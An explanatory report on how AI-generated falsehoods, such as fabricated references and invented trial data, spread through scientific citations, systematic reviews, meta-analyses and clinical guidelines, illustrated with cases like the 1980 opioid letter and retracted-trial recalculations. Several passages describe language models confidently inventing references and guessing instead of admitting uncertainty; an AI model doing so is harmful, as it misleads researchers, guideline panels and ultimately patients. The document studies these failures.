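# How AI-Generated Falsehoods Spread Through Scientific Citations and Evidence Reviews

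## How a published claim becomes evidence, and where AI can make it false

AI-generated falsehoods in the scientific literature include references to papers that do not exist, real papers cited for claims they do not support, and invented data. Most get in when an author drafts a manuscript or finds sources using a language model, a computer system that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text. Researchers cite one another's publications, pool the results and, in medicine, turn the pooled results into advice for doctors. A falsehood in one paper can therefore spread to later papers and to medical advice. How far it spreads depends on what kind of falsehood it is and who checks what at each step.

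### From a trial to a guideline

Suppose a hospital team tests an imaginary migraine drug, velotrine, in a randomised controlled trial. The team assigns patients by chance to velotrine or a dummy pill and counts their migraine days. Because only chance separates the two groups at the start, a clear difference at the end suggests that the drug had an effect. The velotrine patients have 0.6 fewer migraine days a month than the others, and the team writes up the result.

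Researchers may first post the manuscript on a public server as a preprint, which anyone can read and cite before a journal accepts it. Moderators screen submissions to these servers but do not examine the science in depth. A journal then arranges peer review, in which a few researchers from the same field read the manuscript and advise the editor whether to publish it. Reviewers judge whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow. They normally take the data on trust, and few look up every reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that 78.8% of the non-existent references in submissions to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still in the journal version.

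Other authors now cite the trial, and eventually a group of reviewers selects it for a systematic review. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021), a widely used guide to reporting such reviews, defines a systematic review as one that uses explicit, systematic methods to bring together the findings of studies on a clearly stated question. The reviewers search databases, screen titles and abstracts, get the full text of whatever looks relevant and copy out the numbers. Cochrane (2022), an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, also instructs reviewers in its training slides to look for corrections and retractions at this stage. A study can be included without having passed peer review. Page and colleagues count preprints, conference abstracts and even unpublished manuscripts among the documents that can report a study.

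If several trials measured the same thing, the reviewers may combine them in a meta-analysis. Most methods compute a weighted average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain. In a common and simple version each trial supplies an estimate of the effect, Yᵢ, and a standard error, SEᵢ, which measures how uncertain that estimate is:

pooled effect = Σ(Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

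Larger trials have smaller standard errors, so they get more weight. Suppose the velotrine trial found a benefit of 0.6 days with a standard error of 0.5, and a second trial with the same standard error found no benefit. Each gets a weight of 1/0.5², or 4. The pooled benefit is 0.3 days, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.0, so the two trials don't clearly show that the drug works. Then add a third, larger trial with a benefit of 2 days and a standard error of 0.25. Its weight is 16, twice that of the other two together, and the pooled benefit rises to 1.4 days, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.8. If somebody invented the third trial, the pooled result shows a clear benefit only because of made-up data.

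The last step is the clinical guideline. The US Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines guidelines as statements that include recommendations for patient care, based on a systematic review and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A panel that sees a benefit of 1.4 days may well recommend velotrine, and a doctor who follows the recommendation will probably never read the trial reports.

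Trials that turned out to be unreliable have reached guidelines through systematic reviews. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from them. They then traced the reviews with distorted conclusions to 157 guideline documents.

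A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, though the paper usually stays online. Cochrane's editorial *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021) cites one study in which misconduct accounted for 67.4% of retractions, but many others result from honest error. Cochrane's standards keep retracted articles out of its reviews, but only if the notice comes before the review. In Xu and colleagues' sample, which includes only trials in which somebody noticed a problem, the median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter of the trials took about seven and a half years or longer to be retracted.

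### What citations are for, and why authors copy them

Authors cite sources to support a claim, to send readers to earlier work and to give credit for it (Baethge and Jergas, 2025). All three purposes assume that the author has read at least the relevant part of the source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 quotations in medical publications with the works cited. Of these quotations, 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong. In one serious case, authors wrote that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s, so unsupported citations were already common in the medical literature before language models came into use.

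One cause is citation copying, which means taking a reference from another paper's list, or from a tool, without consulting the work cited. When several papers cite an article with the same misprint, the error was probably copied. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used these repeated misprints to estimate how often authors copy citations. In the survey behind *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, roughly 20% of respondents reported that, at least once in the previous three years, they had copied others' citations to give the impression that they had consulted a source.

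*Telephone Games* (Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk, 2026) traces how repeated miscitation made a formula look validated. Experimental psychologists often combine speed and accuracy in an "inverse efficiency score", the mean response time divided by the proportion of correct answers. Many credit the formula to a 1978 chapter by Townsend and Ashby, as 19 papers did in 2023 alone, but it is not in that chapter. It appears briefly, as an illustration, in their 1983 book. A later experimental paper treated the illustration as a suggestion. Further papers added rules for using the score and a name, which Christie had coined in a master's thesis, and the accumulated citations came to look like validation. Liesefeld and colleagues blame an academic culture that places too little value on checking the original source and on admitting when one has not.

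### Why a language model produces references to nothing

Developers train a language model on a body of text, called the training corpus, adjusting the model until it predicts each next word, or piece of a word, well from the words before it. The model learns the form of a reference extremely well, including surnames, a year, a plausible title, a journal and page numbers, but training does not build a catalogue of papers that it could consult later.

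Niimi (2025) reports in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when asked for papers on a method of ranking customers in marketing, gave a neatly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. Some of the author names came from one real study, the start of the title from another and the journal from a third. Niimi then had the model supply 100 computer-science references and checked each by hand. Fifteen were entirely right, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper at all. Accuracy rose with the number of citations the real paper had received, and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced entries almost word for word, probably because famous papers appear often in the training data. The test was small, with one model and 100 references, but the pattern was strong.

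In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain statistically why language models make up facts. Unlike spelling, birthdays and dissertation titles follow no pattern that a model can learn, so a model that has seen one only once or never has no way to work it out. They asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and named a different university. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training corpus, their theory predicts errors on at least 20% of birthday questions after pretraining, the first stage of training.

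Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune for test scores end up with models that guess.

This account explains false birthdays better than false references. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for the first stage of training to make a model hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as references to articles and books. Niimi's result agrees with theirs for much-cited papers. The obscure papers that fill most reference lists probably appear too rarely for a model to learn their details, and its tendency to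 guess then produces false ones.

Models vary widely in how often they invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the models, without web search, on 69 biomedical passages that were each missing one reference. Depending on the model, between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses were fabricated references; among the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate and supplied no reference in about half of its responses. When a model did name a real paper, it often gave the correct first author but made up the coauthors, an error that a hurried reader will miss.

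Fifty of those passages included a fabricated reference when they were published. The models rarely reproduced that reference and usually gave a different one. So when two papers share a fabricated reference, copying is a more likely explanation than separate invention, though one popular model might still give many users the same fabricated reference.

With retrieval, a system first searches the web or a database and then generates its answer with the documents it found as part of its input, rather than from training alone. A reference taken straight from a search result at least exists, but the model can still write a web address that no search returned. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses from ten systems of 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses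 led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. These addresses had probably never existed, though the count would also include any real page that the archive missed. The rate was 10.7% for "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search. Retrieval also does not protect against false papers, which a search will turn up as easily as sound ones.

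### Four kinds of falsehood and their routes

A **fabricated reference** is an entry for a work that does not exist. For example, an author asks a chatbot for evidence on velotrine and receives "Hartmann, Osei and Lindqvist (2022), Velotrine in episodic migraine: a randomised trial", with volume and page numbers, but no such trial took place. Fabricated references are older than AI. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "occasionally even imaginary". Other authors can copy a fabricated entry into their own reference lists, and it can pass from published papers into a training corpus. It can also enter reference databases. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in other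 papers' reference lists.

A reference to a nonexistent paper cannot enter a meta-analysis on its own. Reviewers who look for the full text find nothing, and calculating the pooled effect requires an estimate and a standard error, which someone would also have to invent. The reference does harm by making the sentence that cites it appear to be supported by evidence.

An **unsupported citation** refers to a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose a chatbot writes "velotrine is effective in children" and cites the genuine velotrine trial, which enrolled only adults. Software that checks whether references exist will miss the error, so a reader has to open the trial report to catch it. As authors copy the citation from one another, it can spread as widely as a fabricated reference and reach the discussion section of a review or the background text of a guideline. It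 does not affect a properly conducted meta-analysis, because the reviewers take their numbers from the trial report and not from what others wrote about it.

A **fabricated paper** can spread by every route. For example, someone has a language model generate results for 240 migraine patients who never existed, then writes up the trial and gets it published. The paper has a genuine database entry, a full text that reviewers can retrieve, an effect and a standard error. It can therefore do what the third velotrine trial did in the worked example, and then reach a guideline. Checking that references exist will not stop it, so someone has to question the data.

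The last kind is a **false statement in a review article**, an article that summarises earlier research without adding new data. A review drafted with AI might contain the sentence "velotrine is safe in pregnancy" even though no trial has enrolled a pregnant woman. Review articles are convenient to cite, and Teixeira, Thomaz and colleagues (2013), in *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals*, found that authors cited them significantly more often than ordinary papers. They also found that 15% of the citations they checked credited the review's authors with other people's ideas. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* uses "amplification" for citing a fact from a paper that itself only cites it, which increases belief in the fact without adding data. Meta-analysts who go back to the trials will not pick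 up the pregnancy claim, but a guideline panel that relies on the review might. If the article is a systematic review and the false statement is its pooled result, the panel has little reason to look further.

### What different studies can measure

Researchers have studied retracted papers for much longer than AI-generated falsehoods. They have counted citations after retraction to see how long authors keep using a retracted paper, and recalculated meta-analyses without retracted trials to see how much those trials changed the result. These studies are more useful for understanding fabricated papers than fabricated references, because a journal can't retract a paper that was never published.

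Researchers count fabricated references in published papers by checking reference lists against databases. The count has to allow for references that an automated search fails to match, since some of these are real but misprinted or missing from the index. Other researchers give AI systems false or retracted findings to test whether the systems repeat them, or run training experiments to test how false text in the training corpus affects a later model. To measure what slows the spread, researchers test detection tools and study who sees a correction. Language models have produced fabricated references in large numbers for only about three years, which is too short a time to observe the references spreading through generations of papers, so estimates of how far they will spread have to come from mathematical models of copying.

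## How false and withdrawn papers keep being cited

To find out how long errors survive, some researchers have traced one false or distorted claim through the papers that repeat it, reading how each author cites it. Others have counted citations to hundreds of retracted papers before and after retraction. Tracing shows how an error grows, but researchers usually pick claims that went badly wrong, so they can't use these cases to estimate how common the problem is. Counting covers many more errors but doesn't show why anyone cited the papers.

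### A belief about amyloid in muscle

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this, and the belief was guiding research and treatment trials. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every statement about it in the medical literature and looked at what each one cited, but did no experiments to test whether it was true.

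Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found 766 English-language papers that might discuss β-amyloid or its precursors in muscle disease. Of these, 242 contained statements on whether patients' muscle fibres contain abnormal amounts of these molecules. Greenberg extracted the statements and their 675 citations, which ran up to October 2007, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical of the belief that they do. Greenberg also sorted the papers into those with relevant data from patients' muscle, reviews, experiments on animals or cells, and everything else. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with patient data. Greenberg then built a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is a link from one paper to another.

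Greenberg then ranked the papers with an algorithm like the ones search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The top ten papers all supported the belief, but only four had data from patients, and those four came from one laboratory. Its researchers had not counted how many fibres were affected, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish β-amyloid from its precursor.

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the belief. Three independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven had five or fewer affected fibres, in biopsies that typically contain thousands. In two more of the six papers, researchers from the laboratory that produced the four authoritative ones reported that the precursor molecules also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases, which makes them a poor explanation for this one.

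Later authors mostly ignored these findings. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to patient data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Greenberg calls this **citation bias**. The bias was against the findings rather than the laboratory, since the laboratory's own critical papers were also neglected. Its researchers never cited one of them again, although they cited other patient data on β-amyloid 104 times. Scientists who built animal and cell models of the disease were just as selective, giving the four supportive papers 31 of their 32 citations to patient data.

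Greenberg also simulated a network in which everyone who supported the claim cited the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too. This result follows partly from the method, because extra citations raise a paper's score, but the simulation still shows that authors had enough published data for a balanced view and left half of it out.

The belief also spread through **amplification**, as authors cited papers that had no data on it. From 1996 to 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Critical citations reached only 21, with 28 paths. The path count exaggerates the growth because one citation can be part of many paths. If three papers cite a review that cites four others, those seven citations make twelve two-step paths. The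 path count is more useful for finding the papers through which the belief spread. One review lay on 63% of all the paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. No review mentioned the critical data, so anyone who relied on reviews would not have known they existed.

Some claims gained certainty as authors repeated them, which Greenberg calls **invention**. In one paper, researchers wrote that β-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. Another group cited that paper when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Some version of this claim appeared in 27 papers, with 37 supporting citations. Nine of those citations led to papers that contained nothing about timing. Authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which made findings look peer-reviewed when they were not.

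Some citations nearly reversed the result they cited. One team had found no β-amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the belief, and over the next ten years those three citations became part of 7,848 citation paths supporting it.

The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded proposals that discussed the belief and received nine. Eight of them contained citation bias or invention. In one, the applicants justified their project by stating that the protein accumulates early, but the two papers they cited had presented this as a hypothesis or a likelihood.

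Greenberg suspects an information cascade, in which people go along with the prevailing view because doing so benefits them more than acting on their own knowledge. Repeating an accepted claim makes it easier to publish a paper or win a grant, while researchers who fail to find something have little reason to keep writing about it. The study covers one belief, chosen by a specialist in the disease. Another reader might classify some of the statements differently, but that would not explain a gap as wide as 50 citations to two.

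### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

The belief about β-amyloid began with papers whose authors had argued for it, but the data in a famous letter on opioids could not support the conclusion that later authors drew from it. In a five-sentence letter to *The New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick described 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic. They had found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. According to CBS News, Jick later said that the letter concerned short-term use in hospital and had no bearing on long-term use by outpatients.

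In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed it. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Eleven other letters published in the same journal around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

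The timing suggests that marketing contributed to this. Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid OxyContin entered the market, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. Jick blamed drug companies for using the letter to promote their products as not very addictive. In 2007, OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

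It is harder to establish how much harm the citations did. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about long-term treatment. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) think it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care, and see it as one example of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. A citation count can't settle this because it doesn't measure what doctors read or prescribed.

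The journal has since added an editor's note warning that the letter has been "heavily and uncritically cited", but citations affirming the low risk had already become much less common by then. David Juurlink, one of the researchers who did the count, told the BBC in *Opioid crisis* that the same thing would not happen today, because anyone can read the original online instead of going to a library. That may be too hopeful, since the quotation errors that Baethge and Jergas pooled have not become rarer since the 1980s, even though sources are now far easier to look up.

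Opioid research has another example of amplification. In 1989 researchers coined the term "pseudoaddiction" for the idea that some patients who appear addicted are asking for more opioids because their pain is undertreated. In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) found 224 articles that had discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 added to it or questioned it, using anecdotes or theory, and none tested it empirically.

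### A paper that nobody wrote

Long before chatbots, hundreds of papers cited "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Neither the article nor the journal exists. The publisher Elsevier had used the entry as a sample reference in its instructions to authors. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, noticed it because the first author's name resembled a former colleague's, and then could not find the article anywhere.

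In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found that a paper that didn't exist had been cited 398 times by October 2017 in Web of Science, a large citation index. Nearly 90% of the citations were in conference papers, and about two thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series of conference proceedings. The invented paper was a sample entry in the reference list of a conference's submission template, and some authors had apparently forgotten to delete it when they filled in their own text. The error occurred in less than 0.5% of Procedia's nearly 85,000 papers, but that was enough to produce hundreds of citations.

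Harzing tried to open the 20 most-cited of the papers and succeeded with 12. Eight of those used the reference to support a statement that had nothing to do with scientific writing, which forgetfulness alone does not explain. Harzing suspects that numbered references hid the mistake, perhaps together with a bug in the typesetting software. If the leftover entry stays at number 1 in the list, every "[1]" in the text points to it, and neither the author nor the editor sees a name that looks wrong. Two of the eight papers were almost identical word for word, so the reference may have been copied along with the text.

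Newspapers in several countries covered the story, but the citations continued. In a follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), Harzing counted more than 500. The yearly number had fallen, largely because Elsevier had closed the two Procedia series that produced most of the citations, but the number in journals held fairly steady. Harzing could read 11 of the 19 journal articles from 2018 and 2019 in full, and eight of them again cited the reference for an unrelated statement. Google Scholar, which covers more kinds of documents, showed 1,180 citations in November 2020, according to a page at Rutgers University (2020).

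So a work that does not exist can collect hundreds of citations. Most of these citations, however, came from a shared template rather than from authors copying the reference from one another's papers. The case is therefore weak evidence that fabricated references spread from paper to paper, but much better evidence that authors and editors fail to catch them.

### How often authors cite papers after retraction

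Because retractions are dated, researchers can count how often a paper was cited before and after it was retracted. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, Contreras-Muñoz, Zahn-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) took 408 nursing papers from the Retraction Watch database, a public record of retractions, and looked up their citations in Google Scholar. Of 5,693 citations, 2,688 (47.2%) came after retraction. They describe these as coming at least a year after retraction, but they started counting in the next calendar year, so a paper retracted in December could have been cited only a few weeks later. Of the 388 papers that had been cited at all, 60.3% were cited after retraction.

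Gao, Mao and colleagues (2026) reported a higher share in *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*. They identified 582 retracted papers on tumours of the brain and the rest of the central nervous system in the same database, and got citation counts from Web of Science in April 2026. Of these papers, 515 had been cited at least once, and 462 of those, or 89.7%, had been cited at least once after retraction. The median paper had five citations before retraction and three afterwards, and 182 papers had more citations after retraction than before.

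*Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* (Er-Reguyeg, Boudry and Mouriaux, 2024) reported a steeper drop in citations. The study covered 151 retracted papers on eye diseases found in PubMed, also used Web of Science, and excluded citations from the first year after retraction. The median number of citations fell from 4.0 before retraction to 1.0 after that first year.

The three teams used different indexes and began their counts at different times, so their results do not show that eye researchers pay more attention to retractions than brain tumour researchers. Google Scholar tends to find more citations than Web of Science, as the figures for the non-existent article show. Even within one study, a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead in several ways.

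### Why before-and-after counts mislead

Citation counts before and after retraction are hard to compare because the two periods differ in length. Half of the brain tumour papers were retracted less than 2.2 years after publication. Retractions peaked in 2023, and a typical paper retracted that year had about as long or longer to collect citations afterwards. Some of the 182 papers with more citations after retraction may have had more time to collect them. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated citations per year. For papers retracted for misconduct, the median rate fell by two thirds, from 2.04 a year before retraction to 0.68 afterwards. The raw median for all the papers fell by only 40%, from five citations to three.

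In the ophthalmology study, short follow-up makes the drop look larger than it was. Er-Reguyeg and colleagues finished their searches in August 2023 and didn't count citations from the first year after each retraction. Journals retracted 39 of the 151 papers in 2022, so these had at most eight months in which a later citation could count. Papers retracted in late 2022 or in 2023 had no time at all. This pulls down the median of 1.0, however authors responded to the retractions.

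Citations also depend on a paper's age, usually rising in the first few years after publication and then declining as newer work appears. A ten-year-old paper would receive fewer citations each year even if its journal had never retracted it. If a journal retracts a paper after six months, most of the citations the paper would normally receive are still to come. A yearly rate corrects for the length of the periods but not for the paper's age.

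Researchers can separate the effect of retraction from that of age by using matched controls. They pair each retracted paper with a similar one that has not been retracted, ideally from the same journal and year and with a similar number of early citations, and track citations of both. Suppose citations of the retracted paper fall from 10 a year to 4, a drop of 60%. If citations of its match fall from 10 to 7 over the same years, those of the retracted paper would probably have fallen to about 7 anyway. The retraction then accounts for the drop from 7 to 4, or about 43%. None of the three teams used matched controls, so they cannot separate the two effects.

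*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) compared 335 retracted papers with others in their fields. The retracted papers were about AI, but not necessarily written with it, and about half had more citations than similar publications. The comparison does not separate citations made before retraction from those made after, so it suggests that many retracted papers drew attention, but not that authors ignored the retractions.

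Publication delays also lead authors to cite retracted papers innocently. An author may finish a reference list in March, and a study on it may be retracted in June, before the author's paper appears in October. Er-Reguyeg and colleagues left out the first year after retraction for this reason. Gao and colleagues counted from the date of retraction, so for some of their 462 papers, the only later citation may come from a manuscript that was already with a journal.

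A few papers can also account for much of the total number of later citations. Nursing papers that journals took more than five years to retract had an average of 57 later citations each, compared with 3.2 for those retracted within two years. Only 21 papers were retracted this slowly, but at that average they account for about 1,200 of the 2,688 later citations. Contreras-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that long delays let errors spread. That is plausible, but a paper that has been in print for many years is also better known by the time it is retracted, and an earlier notice might not have prevented all of those citations.

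Not every retracted paper is false. The nursing sample includes ten outdated reviews, some of which Cochrane withdrew because nobody had updated them. These reviews had often been available for years, so they may account for much of the later citation. The publisher Hindawi retracted 254 of the nursing papers in 2023, nearly all because of compromised peer review. Compromised review is a good reason to distrust a paper, but it does not prove that the data are wrong.

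Finally, an author may cite a retracted paper to criticise it or to discuss the retraction. Someone has to read the citing sentences to identify these cases. Leung and colleagues' reviewers did this for the opioid letter and found that 28% of the citing articles did not use it as evidence that addiction was rare. None of the three teams that counted citations of retracted papers read the sentences, so their totals mix authors who relied on a paper with authors who warned against it. However, Er-Reguyeg and colleagues point to earlier research in which authors kept citing retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. They blame this on poor labelling on publishers' websites and in databases.

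After these corrections, it still seems clear that authors cite retracted papers less but do not stop. Retraction also cannot remove citations that are already in print. More than half of the citations to the nursing papers came before retraction or in the same year, and they would remain even if every author had heeded the notices from the following January onwards. Similarly, a retracted trial stays in the meta-analyses that already include it.

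### What carries over to falsehoods made with AI

Research on retracted papers applies most directly to fabricated papers, since journals can retract those too. The older samples appear to include some computer-generated text. Journals listed "randomly generated content" among their reasons for retracting 140 of the nursing papers, most of which probably came out before chatbots were widely used. If journals take as long to catch newer fabricated papers as they took with the brain tumour papers, those papers will be cited many times before the retraction notices appear.

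Greenberg's citation network is a better guide to false statements in review articles. The β-amyloid belief spread mostly through four reviews, and a false sentence in a widely read review drafted with AI could spread in the same way. But a research group kept repeating the β-amyloid claim in its own papers, and drug companies had a commercial reason to promote the opioid letter. Nobody promotes most chatbot errors. People might promote an error that supports a popular theory or helps sell a product, but an error about an obscure detail will probably get few citations.

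The opioid letter is the closest precedent for unsupported citations by language models, but it was unusually easy to put a warning on. The journal had no false data to retract, but one editor's note could reach any reader of the 608 citing articles who looked up the letter. When language models attach wrong claims to real papers, the errors are likely to be scattered over thousands of sources, so a note on any one of them would help few readers. The mistake is in the papers that misuse these sources, so the correction belongs there.

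The non-existent article on scientific writing is the case most like a fabricated reference, but it spread differently because every author got the same entry from a single template. Topaz and colleagues found that language models usually produce a different reference each time, so few fabricated references are likely to gather hundreds of citations, even if their total number grows much larger.

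A fabricated reference also has no publisher's page where a journal could post a notice. Mindwise's *From how to write to how to cite* links to the article on scientific writing using a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to papers. The link leads only to a message that the DOI does not exist. This clearly warns anyone who clicks on it, but authors who copy a reference without looking it up will never see the message. To correct the record, editors would have to find and amend every paper that contains the reference.

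## How retracted trials alter meta-analyses and clinical guidelines

Including a retracted trial in a meta-analysis does more damage than only citing it, because the trial's numbers go into the result. In the first study of the VITALITY project, Xu and colleagues measured this damage by recalculating thousands of meta-analyses without their retracted trials.

### Recalculating 3,902 meta-analyses

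Xu and colleagues searched the Retraction Watch database up to 5 November 2024, read 2,508 full texts, and included 1,330 randomised trials in humans that journals had retracted for any reason. Problems with the data contributed to 70.8% of the retractions, and 12.9% of the trials came from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell manuscripts.

They then searched the citation indexes Google Scholar and Scopus for everything that cited the trials, which turned up 82,398 citations. From these, the team kept the 847 English-language systematic reviews that had used a retracted trial's numbers in at least one meta-analysis comparing two treatments. Reviews that only mentioned a retracted trial did not count, so this measure is much stricter than counting post-retraction citations.

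The 847 reviews contained 4,095 eligible meta-analyses, because reviewers usually pool several outcomes. Two groups of trained volunteers independently copied out the numbers, and three methodologists tried to reproduce each published result with its original method. They reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses from 807 reviews, accepting a match only if the estimate and both ends of its confidence interval came within about 0.01 of the original. They then removed the retracted trials and pooled the rest with the same method, so any difference came from the missing trials.

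| Change after removing retracted trials | All outcomes | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the pooled effect | 8.4% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% | 15.7% | 17.6% |

A change of direction means the estimate crossed the line of no effect, for example from slightly favouring a drug to slightly favouring the placebo. The direction, the significance or both changed in 20.6% of the meta-analyses. The typical meta-analysis had only one retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its trials.

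Some of these changes would occur even if the retracted trials were sound. Removing any trial leaves fewer patients and usually a wider confidence interval, so a result near the threshold can lose significance even if the estimate hardly moves. Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison, so their figures can't separate the effect of false data from the effect of having less data. Significance changed in 15.7% of meta-analyses containing trials retracted for data problems and in 16.0% of those where the trials had been retracted for other reasons. These similar rates suggest that a good part of the change comes from losing trials, although some trials in the second group may also have had unrecorded data problems.

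Removing retracted trials changed both the direction and the significance of the result in 218 meta-analyses. This group seems to include meta-analyses left with no trials, since Xu and colleagues give one as an example. Journals had retracted every trial in 205 of the 4,095 eligible meta-analyses, so most of the 218 probably had no evidence left rather than a reversed result.

### Droperidol against granisetron

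The clearest reversal among their examples concerns two drugs that prevent nausea after surgery. In a 2006 review, Carlisle and colleagues pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron and found that nausea was 36% more common with droperidol (risk ratio 1.36, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.77). The interval excluded 1, the value for equal risk, so the difference was statistically significant and granisetron looked like the better drug.

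Sixteen of those 19 trials are now retracted. The remaining three give a risk ratio of 0.94, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.33. The estimate now favors droperidol, but the interval runs from a risk a third lower to a risk a third higher, so the three trials are far from enough to show which drug is better.

This case is extreme because most of the trials had to be excluded. Removing a single trial can have a similar effect when there are few others.

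### Why small meta-analyses and harm outcomes are fragile

Suppose a meta-analysis contains k trials of equal size, one of them false. If the sound trials average an effect of T and the false one reports F, then

pooled effect = T + (F − T) / k

When a meta-analysis gives k trials equal weight, a false trial moves the pooled result by 1/k of the gap between its result and the average of the others. Suppose that velotrine, the imaginary migraine drug used earlier, has no effect. The sound trials find no benefit, an invented one finds 2 fewer migraine days a month, and each has a standard error of 0.5. With four trials in all, the pooled benefit is 0.5 days and the confidence interval just excludes zero, so the drug appears to work. With 20 trials, the invented one makes almost no difference, because the pooled benefit is only 0.1 days, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.3.

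In the recalculated meta-analyses, the odds that the direction of the effect would change were 2.63 times as high with 10 trials as with 20 or more. The confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.29 to 5.38, but Xu and colleagues found the same tendency for every outcome they examined. An AI-generated trial of a little-studied treatment could therefore distort the evidence more than the same trial of a well-studied one.

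Serious side effects are rare, so estimates of their risk depend on a few patients and can change easily. If three patients on a drug and two in an equally large placebo group have a stroke, the risk ratio is 1.5. Two more strokes on placebo would lower it to 0.75. Meta-analyses of harms also included fewer trials, with a median of six compared with seven for benefits.

Removing retracted trials changed the direction of 11.6% of harm results and 8.0% of benefit results, a modest difference. It was statistically significant, but only 406 of the eligible meta-analyses concerned harms, and the interval around the 11.6% runs from 7.0% to 16.2%. Harm and benefit results were almost equally likely to change in statistical significance. The arithmetic is a better reason to worry about harms than these percentages are.

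### How many guidelines does a retracted trial reach?

The 218 meta-analyses that had changed most came from 68 reviews. Xu and colleagues searched for guidelines that used those reviews and found 157 documents, of which 89 were clinical guidelines in the usual sense, 42 were consensus statements, and the rest were position statements and similar advice.

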